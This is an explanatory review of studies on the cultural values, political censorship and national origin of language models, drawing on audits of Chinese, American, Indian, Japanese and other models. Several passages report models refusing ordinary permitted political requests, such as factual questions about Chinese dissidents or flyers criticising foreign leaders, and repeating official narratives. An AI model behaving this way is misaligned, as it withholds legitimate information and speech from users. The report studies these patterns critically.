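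DeepSeek's low ratings seem to reflect how it answers a personality test as an AI more than a difference between Chinese and American ideas of success. When asked about a person who wants to impress others, it replied that as an AI it had no personal goals or ambitions. Gemini also said that it had no personal desire to impress, but it reasoned that its developers judge its performance and chose "a little like me". The study has no Chinese or American respondents to help test this explanation, and DeepSeek is its only Chinese model.

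These results conflict less than they appear to, because a Chinese model can give less American answers than GPT and still be closer to Americans than to Chinese people. Haslett and colleagues measured both and found that the difference between American and Chinese models was much smaller than their shared tilt toward American values. Segerer, like Negru and colleagues, mainly compared models with one another, which makes the shared tilt hard to see. The topics may also matter, since models could divide differently over internships or working hours than over divorce and casual sex. Haslett and colleagues' study is stronger evidence on whether origin predicts values, because it has five times as many models per country as Negru and colleagues' study and compares them with thousands of individual people.

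### Other countries and languages

A comparison of two countries cannot show that models are specifically American. A Dutch respondent might also turn out closer to Americans than to Chinese people. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* helps here because it covers 20 countries. Its researchers told ten models, five American and five Chinese, to answer Hofstede's 24-item survey as an average person from each country, in each of 20 languages. They scored the results with a "deviation ratio":

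ratio = (the country's distance from the average of all countries) / (the model's error for that country).

A model that answered with the all-country average for every country would score about 1. The United States scored 1.99, far ahead of Germany at 1.13. China scored 0.87, and Bangladesh came last with 0.59. Fifteen of the 20 countries scored below 1, so for most of them the models did worse than the all-country average would have.

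The Chinese models portrayed Americans better than the American models did, whether the questions were in English or Chinese. They also reproduced average Chinese answers less accurately than average American ones. American models fit the United States better when questioned in English and China better when questioned in Chinese, while Chinese models showed the reverse pattern. The best model overall was GLM-4, a Chinese model with only 9 billion parameters. The researchers assigned a nationality every time, so their study tests how well a model can imitate a population, which is closer to cultural knowledge than to the values it expresses unprompted.

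Rystrøm and colleagues tested whether models match local opinion better as they improve in languages other than English, using three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and three OpenAI models. Among the Gemma models, those with better scores on language tests also matched local opinion better in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this held only in English, and in Dutch the models with better language scores matched opinion worse. Even the best match with local opinion was a correlation of only about 0.4.

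The researchers suggest that language skill may help up to a threshold, beyond which other factors matter more. This seems plausible, since a model with poor Danish may misunderstand the question, and fixing that will improve its answers. But a language test mostly checks whether the model understands and uses Danish correctly, and a model can do both perfectly while giving the same opinions it would give in English. The American tilt also varied by language. In Dutch, five of the six models were closer to American than to Dutch opinion, compared with three in Danish and none in Portuguese.

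The language of the question may have a larger effect on other measures. Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, gave 260 World Values Survey items to GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered by language more than by model. This result may be compatible with the small language effect that Haslett and colleagues found, because the two teams measured different things. Han and Liu compared the models' answers with each other, and answers can change a lot between languages without getting much closer to those of Chinese people. Han and Liu also used many more of the survey's questions. Both findings are evidence against the maker's country being a strong predictor of a model's answers.

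### Audits from 2026

Most of the models above are one to three years old, and a newer generation could have diverged. The Economist put World Values Survey questions to 25 frontier models for an article in June 2026. According to the extracts in Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), most models fell in the secular, self-expressive quarter of the cultural map, and went further in that direction than the Western countries in that quarter. On questions from a survey of American voters, all the models were much closer to Joe Biden's voters than to Donald Trump's. "American values" is therefore a loose name for the tilt, since many Americans would not recognize these answers as theirs.

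The models did not group by country on the map. In *AI Worldviews* (Tunguz, 2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 were almost in the same place, as were the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.6 Flash. DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, from the same company, were at opposite ends of the traditional-to-secular scale. The shared tilt had exceptions from both countries. Grok, made by the American company xAI, was more traditional than nearly all countries, and DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, was the only socially conservative model on the voter questions.

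Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) placed ten models on the same map in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*. Most were small or older models, but the set included Claude Sonnet 4.6. All ten were on the self-expression side. The four Chinese models scored between 1.81 and 3.38 on the self-expression scale, inside the American range of 0.88 to 6.05. Two small Qwen models were more secular than any American model, but a larger Qwen model was not. These positions are very imprecise. Making the prompt friendlier or more combative moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries. In 42% of model-question combinations, noise from wording and random variation exceeded the differences between models. The evidence is therefore good enough to show which side of the map the models are on, but hardly good enough to rank them.

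Two audits from September 2026 compare models with particular groups of people. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) had an American, a Polish and a Chinese model answer as people of different ages, sexes and levels of education in the three countries. None of the models did best on its home country. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, did worse on China than on the other two countries, with an error of 0.436 out of a maximum of 1. It was about a third of the size of the other two models, which may explain its weak performance overall but not why it did worst on its own country.

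*Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) audited JEV, a model that outputs a probability for each option instead of text. Without a persona, JEV's answers were closer to those it gave with an American persona than to those it gave with a Saudi persona. The comparison used no answers from real Saudis or Americans, so it depends on how accurately the model portrays them.

### Where the shared tilt might come from

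Surveys of finished models cannot isolate the cause of a model's cultural leaning, because they cannot separate a company's nationality from its other choices. Chinese and American developers use much of the same web text and similar post-training methods, and some may train on other companies' outputs. A Chinese model might give American answers because of the text it learned from, or because post-training removed a Chinese leaning in its base model. Few leading developers publish enough about their data for outsiders to check. Still, the results should differ somewhat depending on which explanation is correct.

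Web text is the obvious candidate explanation. Haslett and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of it is in English. Across the 20 countries in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, models fitted a country better if more of the web was in its main language. But the United States is so far ahead on both fit and share of the web that it alone could produce most of this correlation, and the calculation counts all English pages toward its share, including those that British, Indian and Nigerian people wrote. Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931, provides better evidence. In The Economist's test, its answers rated God as extremely important and described it as very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain. American models also vary with the language of the text they draw on. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI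 models can’t hallucinate* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus were more favorable to Beijing when researchers questioned them in Chinese instead of English. Text can clearly affect a model's judgments, but it is harder to say whether it accounts for the tilt in Chinese models without knowing how much Chinese text they learned from.

Post-training could also produce the tilt. Developers in both countries train assistants to be harmless, and avoiding harm is close to the value measured as care on the moral questionnaire. This fits the finding that Chinese and American models rated care about equally highly. Removing the care statements reduced the tilt on that questionnaire by about a third, from .175 to .119, so training for harmlessness probably explains part of the tilt but leaves much of it unexplained. Such training could also explain why models reject corporal punishment. It doesn't obviously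 explain why they tolerate casual sex, unless the people who write the training examples bring in other liberal assumptions about what counts as harm.

Negru and colleagues favor post-training because, they argue, the web is too large for developers to have manipulated their pretraining data substantially. This is not a strong argument, since a developer can change the data a great deal just by choosing how much Chinese text to include. Tunguz attributes the distance between DeepSeek's two models on The Economist's map to different post-training choices, but the company may well have also changed its pretraining data between the two versions.

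Rystrøm and colleagues chose Danish and Dutch partly to test whether a model's opinions come from its pretraining text or from post-training in English. Each language is spoken mainly in one country, so questions in Danish should bring out Danish opinions if pretraining text determines them, and American opinions if English post-training does. The Dutch results mostly fitted the post-training explanation, the Danish results were split, and the Portuguese results fitted the pretraining explanation. Portuguese might differ because there is probably much more Portuguese text online than Danish or Dutch, but three languages are too few to establish that.

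A model can also acquire the tilt through distillation, or training on another model's answers. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on outputs from GPT models, and there are anecdotes of DeepSeek identifying itself as GPT-4. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are close on the map, which is consistent with distillation, although Gemini and Qwen are also close. Distillation could explain how the tilt spread from American to Chinese models but, as Haslett and colleagues acknowledge, not how the American models acquired it.

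Chinese companies may also have chosen these answers to suit customers abroad. Haslett and colleagues think this is less likely than an unplanned effect of standard data and methods. Comparing the versions that a company offers at home and abroad could test this, but none of these studies did so. To separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training, researchers would instead need to question base models directly or change one stage of training while keeping the other fixed.

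## Censorship and official positions in Chinese models

Chinese law regulates what models say about the Communist Party much more closely than what they say about divorce. Many Chinese models either refuse to answer questions about protests, dissidents and Taiwan or repeat the government's line. This is the strongest evidence that a model's country of origin matters. It also matters to other governments how models acquire this behavior and whether another developer can remove it.

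### What Chinese law requires

In the summer of 2023, the Chinese government issued its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the requirements. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism and harmony. It also bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies must use lawful training data and prevent illegal content by screening outputs and retraining their models. Before releasing a service that could shape public opinion or mobilize people, they must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover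 Effects of Political Alignment*.

These rules can affect a model through its pretraining text. Censors have spent decades removing posts about protests, so a Chinese corpus contains little about protests, while state media supplies plenty of approved text. A developer can filter the corpus further. The developer can also use post-training to teach the model to refuse certain questions or answer them with the official line.

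Pan and Xu's account of a 2025 enforcement campaign includes an example of the first route. The regulator reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and set strict standards for collecting web text. Other companies improved filters that block sensitive content. Such filters can work outside the model. Baidu's Ernie Bot service, for example, responds to some questions by suggesting a new topic and erasing the conversation.

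### Refusals and official lines

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each in most cases. They took the topics from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Chinese Wikipedia pages and events censored on social media. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%.

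The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even after the researchers excluded refusals. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. It is hard to tell whether such an answer comes from deliberate censorship or from the model guessing because its training data contained almost nothing about Liu.

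Pan and Xu tried to rule out explanations other than regulation. If Chinese developers simply had weaker technology or different customers, their models should refuse harmless questions too, but the difference between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. This does not rule out an effect of missing text, because Pan and Xu had checked that information on those 30 topics was available on Baidu, a censored search engine. Their comparison of languages is better evidence against that explanation. Every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. English text about Chinese dissidents is plentiful, so a shortage of text cannot easily explain refusals in English.

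ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one that predated the 2023 rules. This is consistent with regulation increasing refusals, although Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its low refusal rate. They do not claim causation, and seven of the nine models in their study date from 2023.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that overall differences in refusal rates between countries depended on which models it included. It therefore also compared how each model responded to versions of the same political request that differed only in whether they concerned China, a foreign country or a fictional place. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China, which general caution does not obviously explain.

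The team also varied whether a request helped people organize and whether it supported or opposed the government. The first had more effect on refusals. Chinese models refused requests to mobilize people more often, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that might bring people together. The models were less selective than the censors and also refused some criticism that was unlikely to organize anyone.

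A model can also answer a question with the official line. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested for this through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reports that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as four American models did. CAISI is part of a government that competes with China in AI, and the announcement includes a cabinet secretary's remark that "American AI dominates", so a reader might want confirmation from another source. Pan and Xu's results are consistent with NIST's finding.

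How often a Chinese model's answers match the official line depends heavily on the language of the question. DeepSeek V3.1's answers matched misleading party talking points 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) found that answers from this Moonshot AI model matched about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A school in Mexico using Kimi K2 Thinking in Spanish would therefore see far fewer of these talking points than a school in Chengdu using it in Chinese. The two evaluations used different questions, so their scores are not comparable.

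### State media in training text

Chinese state media also affects models made outside China. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models. They compared overlapping five-word sequences from each Chinese document with government-scripted articles and material from an official Communist Party study app. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. That is roughly 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia, according to the study's companion page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2026) describes how the same phrasing moves through newspapers, apps and reposts until it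 looks like ordinary web text.

The researchers could not inspect the training data of commercial models, so they tested whether the models had memorized phrases from state media. Given the first half of a distinctive phrase, the models supplied the second half 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from general web text.

Waight and colleagues tested whether Chinese state media changes a model's answers by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an American model whose original data contained little or none of it. After only 6,400 state-scripted news articles, the model's answers to political questions in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems. Osmonbekov reports that when the team asked whether China is an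 autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model retrained on 64,000 articles described China as democratic and used the party's phrase "people's democracy".

The 6,400 articles amount to about 0.2% of the matching documents in CulturaX. So few articles might not have the same effect in ordinary pretraining, where state media is mixed with much other text and post-training follows. But the experiment shows that a model can acquire a government's positions without domestic pretraining, since this one started from weights that an American company had trained.

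Commercial models show the pattern expected from the experiment. Waight and colleagues asked them about Chinese leaders and institutions in both languages, and nine people compared the answers without knowing which language each came from. They judged the Chinese answer more favorable in 75.3% of comparisons. Osmonbekov reports that in an audit of individual models, the figure ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus.

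The team then extended the test to 37 countries with one dominant language. Models described the government more favorably in the local language than in English where the press was less free, but language made little difference where the press was freest. This comparison is correlational, and models might also adjust their tone to the likely readers of each language. If state media explains the difference, though, a government that controls its press already influences how American models describe it to its citizens. Training on more local text would probably strengthen that influence, whether or not the public shares the government's views.

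*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* reaches a compatible result using a classifier that distinguishes sanitized from unsanitized Chinese text with 91% accuracy. It reports evidence of censorship bias in every model it evaluated.

### Political defaults in American models

American models also refuse some political requests, and do so unevenly. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested eight models from American companies and two from DeepSeek. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online content. Its researchers asked for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in five countries that punish political criticism, including China and Thailand, and in five places that mostly do not, including the United States and Taiwan. They sent every request in English from Australia, where none of the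 restrictive laws apply. The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the others.

Other models besides the two from DeepSeek contribute to this difference. Osmonbekov reports that a version of Claude Sonnet and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick each refused all five requests for a flyer criticizing Xi Jinping but wrote all five criticizing Donald Trump. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests for flyers or limericks about any country, so a company can evidently build a capable model without these refusals.

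When the models gave opinions about the freer countries, they were also more likely to say that a user should support the government, often citing democratic values or civic duty. In the restrictive countries, they were more likely to advise against joining a protest, usually because of the danger. Warning an opponent of the Thai monarchy that protesting is dangerous is not the same as approving of the monarchy.

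In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), Yadav, Ortu and colleagues tried to separate political censorship from ordinary caution about harm. Their methods included hiding the political intent of a request and removing the concept of politics from a model's internal representations. Most of the seven models they studied showed some form of censorship.

Claude and Llama also refused more requests about China than about other countries, so this pattern in Liu and colleagues' experiment does not by itself prove that a Chinese developer is complying with censorship rules. The preference for blocking even pro-government mobilization is more distinctive, as are the very high refusal rates that Pan and Xu found on factual questions. The American models' refusals look more like excessive caution about foreign laws than an attempt to promote an American position, though the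 Oversight Board could not determine their cause.

### Whether later training removes the official line

A developer in Tokyo who downloads a Chinese model avoids the filters on the Chinese company's own service but keeps any restrictions in the weights. Liu and colleagues found the higher refusal rate on questions about China among open-weight models too, so some of the censorship is probably in the weights.

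In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity tried to remove the censorship from DeepSeek-R1 by post-training it to answer questions that the original avoided. It released the result as R1 1776. According to Perplexity, the new model discussed these topics much more readily and kept its reasoning ability.

Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports on a July 2026 test in which the San Francisco company CTGT trained a smaller model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. CTGT compared the two models on 152 pairs of questions, each with one question about China and a similar one that did not mention it. DeepSeek answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the new model answered that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". The new model generally did not inherit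 the censorship. But CTGT tested only one pair of models and built the new one for financial reasoning. The new model also learned from DeepSeek's outputs rather than starting with its weights, so the test provides little evidence about how hard it is to remove censorship from DeepSeek itself.

Sakana AI's first Namazu models, in March 2026, were post-trained versions of DeepSeek, Llama and gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. For the version it released to developers in August, Sakana AI further trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on in-house data. The aims included better Japanese, fewer unnecessary refusals on certain topics and less biased answers. Its score on the FairPoliticsQA test rose from 34.1% to 56.3%. Sakana also reports that the model kept Kimi's high performance in mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

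*Sakana Namazu*, Sakana AI's product page, describes FairPoliticsQA as a test of whether answers stay neutral instead of leaning toward any one country's values. Sakana designed both the test and the training, so the training may have suited this test unusually well. An outside evaluation on other questions would be more convincing. Still, a 22-point rise from a stage that left general ability intact is good evidence that post-training can change much of a Chinese model's political behavior.

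Sakana's training closed only about a third of the gap between Kimi's score and 100%. Some of the Chinese government's positions may remain in the weights from the pretraining text, or Sakana may have used too few examples to remove them. Or the test may be so strict that most models fail much of it. Scores for American models and for a Japanese model trained from scratch would help decide between these explanations, but Sakana's announcement compares Namazu only with Kimi.

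Political neutrality is also different from cultural fit. Sakana interprets the higher score as a sign that Namazu answers with more Japan-specific knowledge and context, but the test penalizes leaning toward any country, so it cannot show that. South Korea, for instance, objected when GPT-4 gave a neutral answer about Dokdo. A government that wants a model to state its official position would have to train the model to do so, and the Llama experiment suggests that it could use a foreign base model.

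## National models tested on their own countries

If domestic pretraining makes a model fit a culture, national models should at least beat foreign ones on questions about their own countries. Many of the national models researchers have tested did not. But most of the models that failed to were small, and several were adapted from foreign ones, so the results are hard to interpret.

### Indian models on Indian values and customs

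The most detailed comparison comes from India. *Fluent but Foreign*, the latest version of a study by Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026), tested six models made for Indian users and six made for users anywhere. The largest Indian model, Sarvam-M, has 24 billion parameters. Sarvam AI made it by further training a model from the French company Mistral, and it is not one of the two models that Sarvam trained from scratch. The other five, Nanda, Krutrim-2, Airavata, Aryabhatta and Gajendra, have between 7 and 12 billion parameters. GPT-4o was the only leading commercial model tested.

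With the team's default prompt, every Indian model was farther from India on the map of cultural values than the average American was. With other prompts, this was still true of most models, but not all.

Results on the 94 opinion questions were more mixed. Sarvam-M had an average similarity of 0.44 with Indian opinion and 0.55 with American opinion, a lean of about a fifth of the maximum possible. Krutrim-2 and Nanda also leaned American. But Airavata and Gajendra were about equally close to both countries, and Aryabhatta was slightly closer to India. Four of the six Indian models were closer to Indian opinion than Americans are, whose similarity with it is 0.48.

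That last result is weaker evidence of fit than it seems, because random answers also score well on this measure. On the question about drinking alcohol, for example, a model choosing randomly among the three answers would have a similarity of about 0.65 with Indians, compared with 0.51 for Americans. Airavata and Gajendra did little better than random guessing on the etiquette test, so some of their apparent agreement with Indians may come from near-random answers.

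Four of the Indian models are further-trained versions of foreign models that the team also tested. Their scores show roughly what the Indian training changed:

| Foreign model → Indian version | Similarity to Indian opinion | Indian customs (CulturalBench) | Indian etiquette (NormAd, country named) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 0.33 → 0.44 | 81% → 79% | 61% → 35% |
| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 0.23 → 0.59 | 50% → 53% | 48% → 38% |
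| Llama 2 → Airavata | 0.47 → 0.58 | 57% → 52% | 36% → 36% |
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 0.47 → 0.61 | 57% → 45% | 36% → 37% |

Similarity to Indian opinion rose in every pair, but similarity to American opinion also rose, by at least about two thirds as much. Knowledge of Indian customs fell in three of the four pairs. GPT-4o answered 85% of the customs questions correctly, more than any Indian model.

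The largest change was Sarvam-M's 26-point drop on Indian etiquette, which amounts to seven or eight scenes because there were only 29. In one scene, a guest passes the salt with her left hand at a dinner in India. The Mistral model correctly called this unacceptable, and Sarvam-M accepted it. Sarvam-M still did worse than the Mistral model when the prompt stated the relevant rule, 64% to 78%, so part of the loss was in applying rules rather than knowing them. A general decline cannot fully explain the drop, because Sarvam-M did slightly better than the Mistral model on American scenes when the prompt named only the country.

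Agarwal and colleagues compared the Indian models with the foreign companies' finished assistants, but Indian developers often started from the base model and did their own post-training, so these are not true before-and-after scores. They defend the comparison by arguing that teaching a model to follow instructions adds no new facts. That may be right, but good post-training can help a model use the facts it has, and Google and Meta probably do it better than a small team can. Some of the losses in the table may be due to this difference in post-training.

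The team also ran a writing experiment with 115 Indian participants to see whether the test results matter in use. Each person wrote about their favorite festival, food and public figure, and wrote an email asking their boss for time off. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions from Sarvam-M or GPT-4o. Essays written with Sarvam-M were only slightly more similar to the unassisted essays than those written with GPT-4o (0.575 against 0.559 on a measure of textual similarity). Sarvam-M's first suggestion for a food or public figure was non-Indian 92% of the time (pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey, for example). For festivals, it usually suggested Diwali, while GPT-4o suggested Christmas. But when one participant chose India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested celebrating with a barbecue, an American Independence Day custom.

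Agarwal and colleagues blame the training data, arguing that such limited training in Hindi cannot offset pretraining on a web written mostly by Western users. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English instruction sets into Indian languages and added little original Hindi text, such as 6,000 how-to articles. Agarwal and colleagues call for large collections of untranslated Indian text. Their hypothesis is reasonable, but the study cannot confirm it because they did not vary the data. The evidence also fits the simpler explanation that the developers taught the models to speak Hindi but never tried to teach them much about India.

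### Exams and human judges in six countries

Chae and colleagues also found that two national models scored lower than GPT-4o in their home languages. They gave ten models 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions in each of six languages, taken from sources such as naturalization tests, school exams and civil service exams. GPT-4o answered 87.6% of the Korean questions correctly, compared with 71.7% for HyperClovaX, from the Korean company Naver. In French, GPT-4o scored 98.1% and Mistral's largest model scored 95.2%.

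China was the exception. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B beat GPT-4o on the Chinese questions, 85.3% to 81.7%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 109 questions, which would make the lead four questions. Qwen2-7B, about a tenth of the size of Qwen2-72B, got the same score, which is unusual. The questions came from C-Eval, a published test that Alibaba uses to show its models' ability in Chinese, so the company may have tuned both models for it, or the questions may have been in their training data.

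Fifteen native speakers also rated the models' writing from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had produced it. They read answers to questions about local customs and continuations of well-known local novels. For cultural fit in Korean, GPT-4o scored higher than HyperClovaX on the answers (4.8 to 4.3) but lower on the continuations (4.3 to 4.7). Typhoon, a Thai model, scored 3.0 in Thai on both tasks, and GPT-4o scored 4.0. Each language had only two or three judges on average, so a half-point difference means little. Typhoon's low ratings are more convincing because it also did worse on the exam questions, scoring 45.8% to GPT-4o's 72.7%.

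One of the national models, Nordic-Llama3, was tested on questions about Norway rather than its home country, Sweden. It comes from AI Sweden, a research center that aimed to serve the Nordic languages generally.

### Size and starting point

Most of these comparisons don't separate the effect of a model's nationality from the effect of its size. Typhoon has 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o is presumably many times larger. A larger model retains more of its training data, including text about Thailand, so it could easily beat a small Thai model on Thai questions even if the Thai developers chose their data better.

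Some of the national models do better when compared with models of similar size. HyperClovaX beat the largest French and Chinese models on the Korean questions by more than 14 points. Among the models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, Exaone, from the Korean company LG, did best in Korean, and Qwen2-7B led in Chinese by 30 points. According to Chae and colleagues, Naver and LG trained their models mainly on large Korean corpora. On the French questions, however, Qwen2-7B beat Mistral's small model.

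Typhoon and Nordic-Llama3, unlike the Korean models, are adaptations of Meta's Llama 3 8B, and neither beat the original on the questions most closely tied to its own country. Typhoon scored 45.8% in Thai to Llama's 47.1%, and Nordic-Llama3 scored 61.4% in Norwegian to Llama's 62.4%. Prompts designed to defeat safety training also worked two to three times as often on both models as on Llama. This suggests that the adaptation damaged some of what Meta had trained into the model, much as Sarvam-M seems to have lost some of its knowledge of etiquette.

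The failures of Typhoon and Airavata are therefore evidence about small teams fine-tuning small foreign models. They provide very little evidence about what a country would get by pretraining a large model on its own text. They also do not show that adaptation cannot work, since a better-funded team with more local data might do much better.

Agarwal and colleagues anticipate the objection that the models they tested are too small to matter. They reply that developers already market these models as culturally grounded, and that the models are prototypes for much larger investments. Both points are good reasons to run the tests and to doubt the marketing, but neither removes the problem of size.

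### What local text adds: Japan and the Basque Country

Japan has enough models of different kinds to separate some of these factors. In *Why We Build Local Large Language Models*, Saito, Mizuki and colleagues (2024) tested 35 models on 19 Japanese and English benchmarks. Some were English or multilingual models, some were English models whose pretraining a Japanese team had continued on 18 to 175 billion tokens of Japanese, and some were Japanese models trained from scratch on 130 to 1,050 billion. The study included only base models, so differences in post-training could not affect the results.

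They then used principal component analysis to look for a small number of underlying abilities that would account for most of the differences in scores. General ability explained about 65% of the variation. Another 15% came from an ability that mattered mainly for quiz questions about Japan and for translating English into Japanese.

To find out where each ability came from, the team estimated how much computation had gone into each language. For a model with *N* parameters that trained on *D*ₗ tokens of language *l*, they defined

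Bₗ = *N* × *D*ₗ

and compared its logarithm with the ability scores. Japanese ability had a correlation of 0.78 with computation spent on Japanese text and only 0.16 with computation spent on English. General ability had a correlation of 0.92 with computation spent on English. Models that were good at mathematics, coding or school subjects in English were nearly always good at them in Japanese too, so a country does not need much local text for those.

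This is good evidence that local text matters for local knowledge. It does not favor training from scratch over continued pretraining, because *B*ₗ counts Japanese tokens from both equally. Saito and colleagues found the same pattern among just the 20 models trained from scratch. The quiz questions covered topics like history, geography and famous people, and mostly tested the kind of fact found in Japanese Wikipedia. None of the benchmarks measured values.

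A Basque study shows the same effect in a much smaller language. *BertaQA* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,756 trivia questions, about half of them on Basque subjects such as traditional dances and champions of the ball game pelota. Llama 2 70B answered 49.2% of the Basque questions correctly in English, where guessing would give 33.3%. After continued pretraining on Basque text, it answered 62.6% correctly. This test was also in English, so the model had learned something about the Basque Country and not just how to read the questions. Its score on questions of worldwide interest fell by four points.

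The adapted model still did worse than GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 72.2% on the same Basque questions. Meta's next model, Llama 3 70B, scored 59.6% without any special Basque training, almost as much as the adapted version of its predecessor. A national or regional developer that adapts a foreign model can therefore lose most of its advantage when the next one comes out, unless it repeats the work.

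### Japanese models trained from scratch

The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Tokyo developer Preferred Networks, offers the closest thing to a fair comparison of domestic pretraining and adaptation. It compares the company's own models, pretrained in Japan, with adapted and foreign models of about the same size. The questions cover Japanese idioms, civics, geography and history, and were written in Japanese rather than translated from English.

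| Parameters | Pretrained in Japan | Foreign model adapted in Japan | Foreign model |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 billion | PLaMo 2.1: 87% | Llama 3.1 Swallow: 87% | Qwen3: 79% |
| 31 to 32 billion | PLaMo 2: 90% | ABEJA-Qwen2.5: 91% | Qwen2.5: 84% |

Training on Japanese text raised scores by about seven or eight points, and it made almost no difference whether a team trained a model from scratch or adapted an existing one. Most of the gain was in history, where Qwen2.5 scored 62%, its adapted version 77%, and PLaMo 2, which was trained from scratch, 78%. But Sarashina2-7B, another Japanese model trained from scratch, scored 67%, well below the unadapted Qwen3.

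This is strong evidence against the claim that a country needs domestic pretraining for cultural knowledge, at least where a language has as much text as Japanese. It also comes from a company that had an interest in reporting the opposite. The comparison was not fully controlled, because the teams used different data, and Preferred Networks added machine translations of English text to its Japanese corpus. Its models did slightly better on a separate test of how well they write Japanese, 0.82 to 0.77 for the larger pair and 0.73 to 0.70 for the smaller, with the foreign models well behind, so starting from scratch may help slightly with style.

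*Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) reports a similar result with other models. The Swallow team's adaptation of Llama 3.1 8B raised its score on one Japanese quiz from 27.5% to 65.5%, and on another from 30.7% to 58.3%. LLM-jp-3.1, a 13-billion-parameter model pretrained in Japan, scored 69.4% and 51.2% on the same quizzes. Adaptation does not always produce such gains, however. Bakeneko, a Japanese version of Qwen2.5, gained about three points on one quiz and lost about three on the other.

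Takase and Honda argue that continued pretraining is no cheaper than training from scratch as a way to teach a model about Japan, a conclusion more favorable to from-scratch training than these scores suggest. They find that cultural scores rise with the logarithm of the computation used to train on Japanese text, and that adapted and from-scratch models lie on roughly the same line. Their conclusion is plausible, but the line explains only 57% of the variation, and they had to estimate how much Japanese text most of the models were trained on.

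But the calculation leaves out the benefit of starting with a model that can already reason. A team that adapts Qwen pays only for training on Japanese text. On difficult academic questions in Japanese, the three adapted 32-billion-parameter models scored between 58% and 65%, while the two from-scratch models scored about 30%, partly because they are smaller. To close the gap, a from-scratch developer would have to pay for a great deal of training unrelated to Japan.

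Neither Japanese study tested a frontier model on its cultural questions. Preferred Networks did compare PLaMo 2 31B with OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini on a broader Japanese benchmark, where they scored 0.67 and 0.64 respectively. GPT-4o beat much larger national models in Korean, so PLaMo might not beat the strongest foreign models of 2026 on Japanese history.

### Values in models trained on local text

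The Japanese and Basque studies are about knowledge. There is much less evidence on whether pretraining on local text also gives a model local values, and that evidence does not look promising.

Krutrim-2 is the only Indian model in Agarwal and colleagues' study that seems to have been pretrained from scratch in India. Of the six Indian models, it scored highest on etiquette (50%) and second highest on customs (73%), but its similarity to Indian opinion was the lowest (0.35). This is consistent with local pretraining teaching a model facts about a country but not the judgments of its people. However, this is a single model tested on small sets of questions, and Agarwal and colleagues are not certain how its developer trained it.

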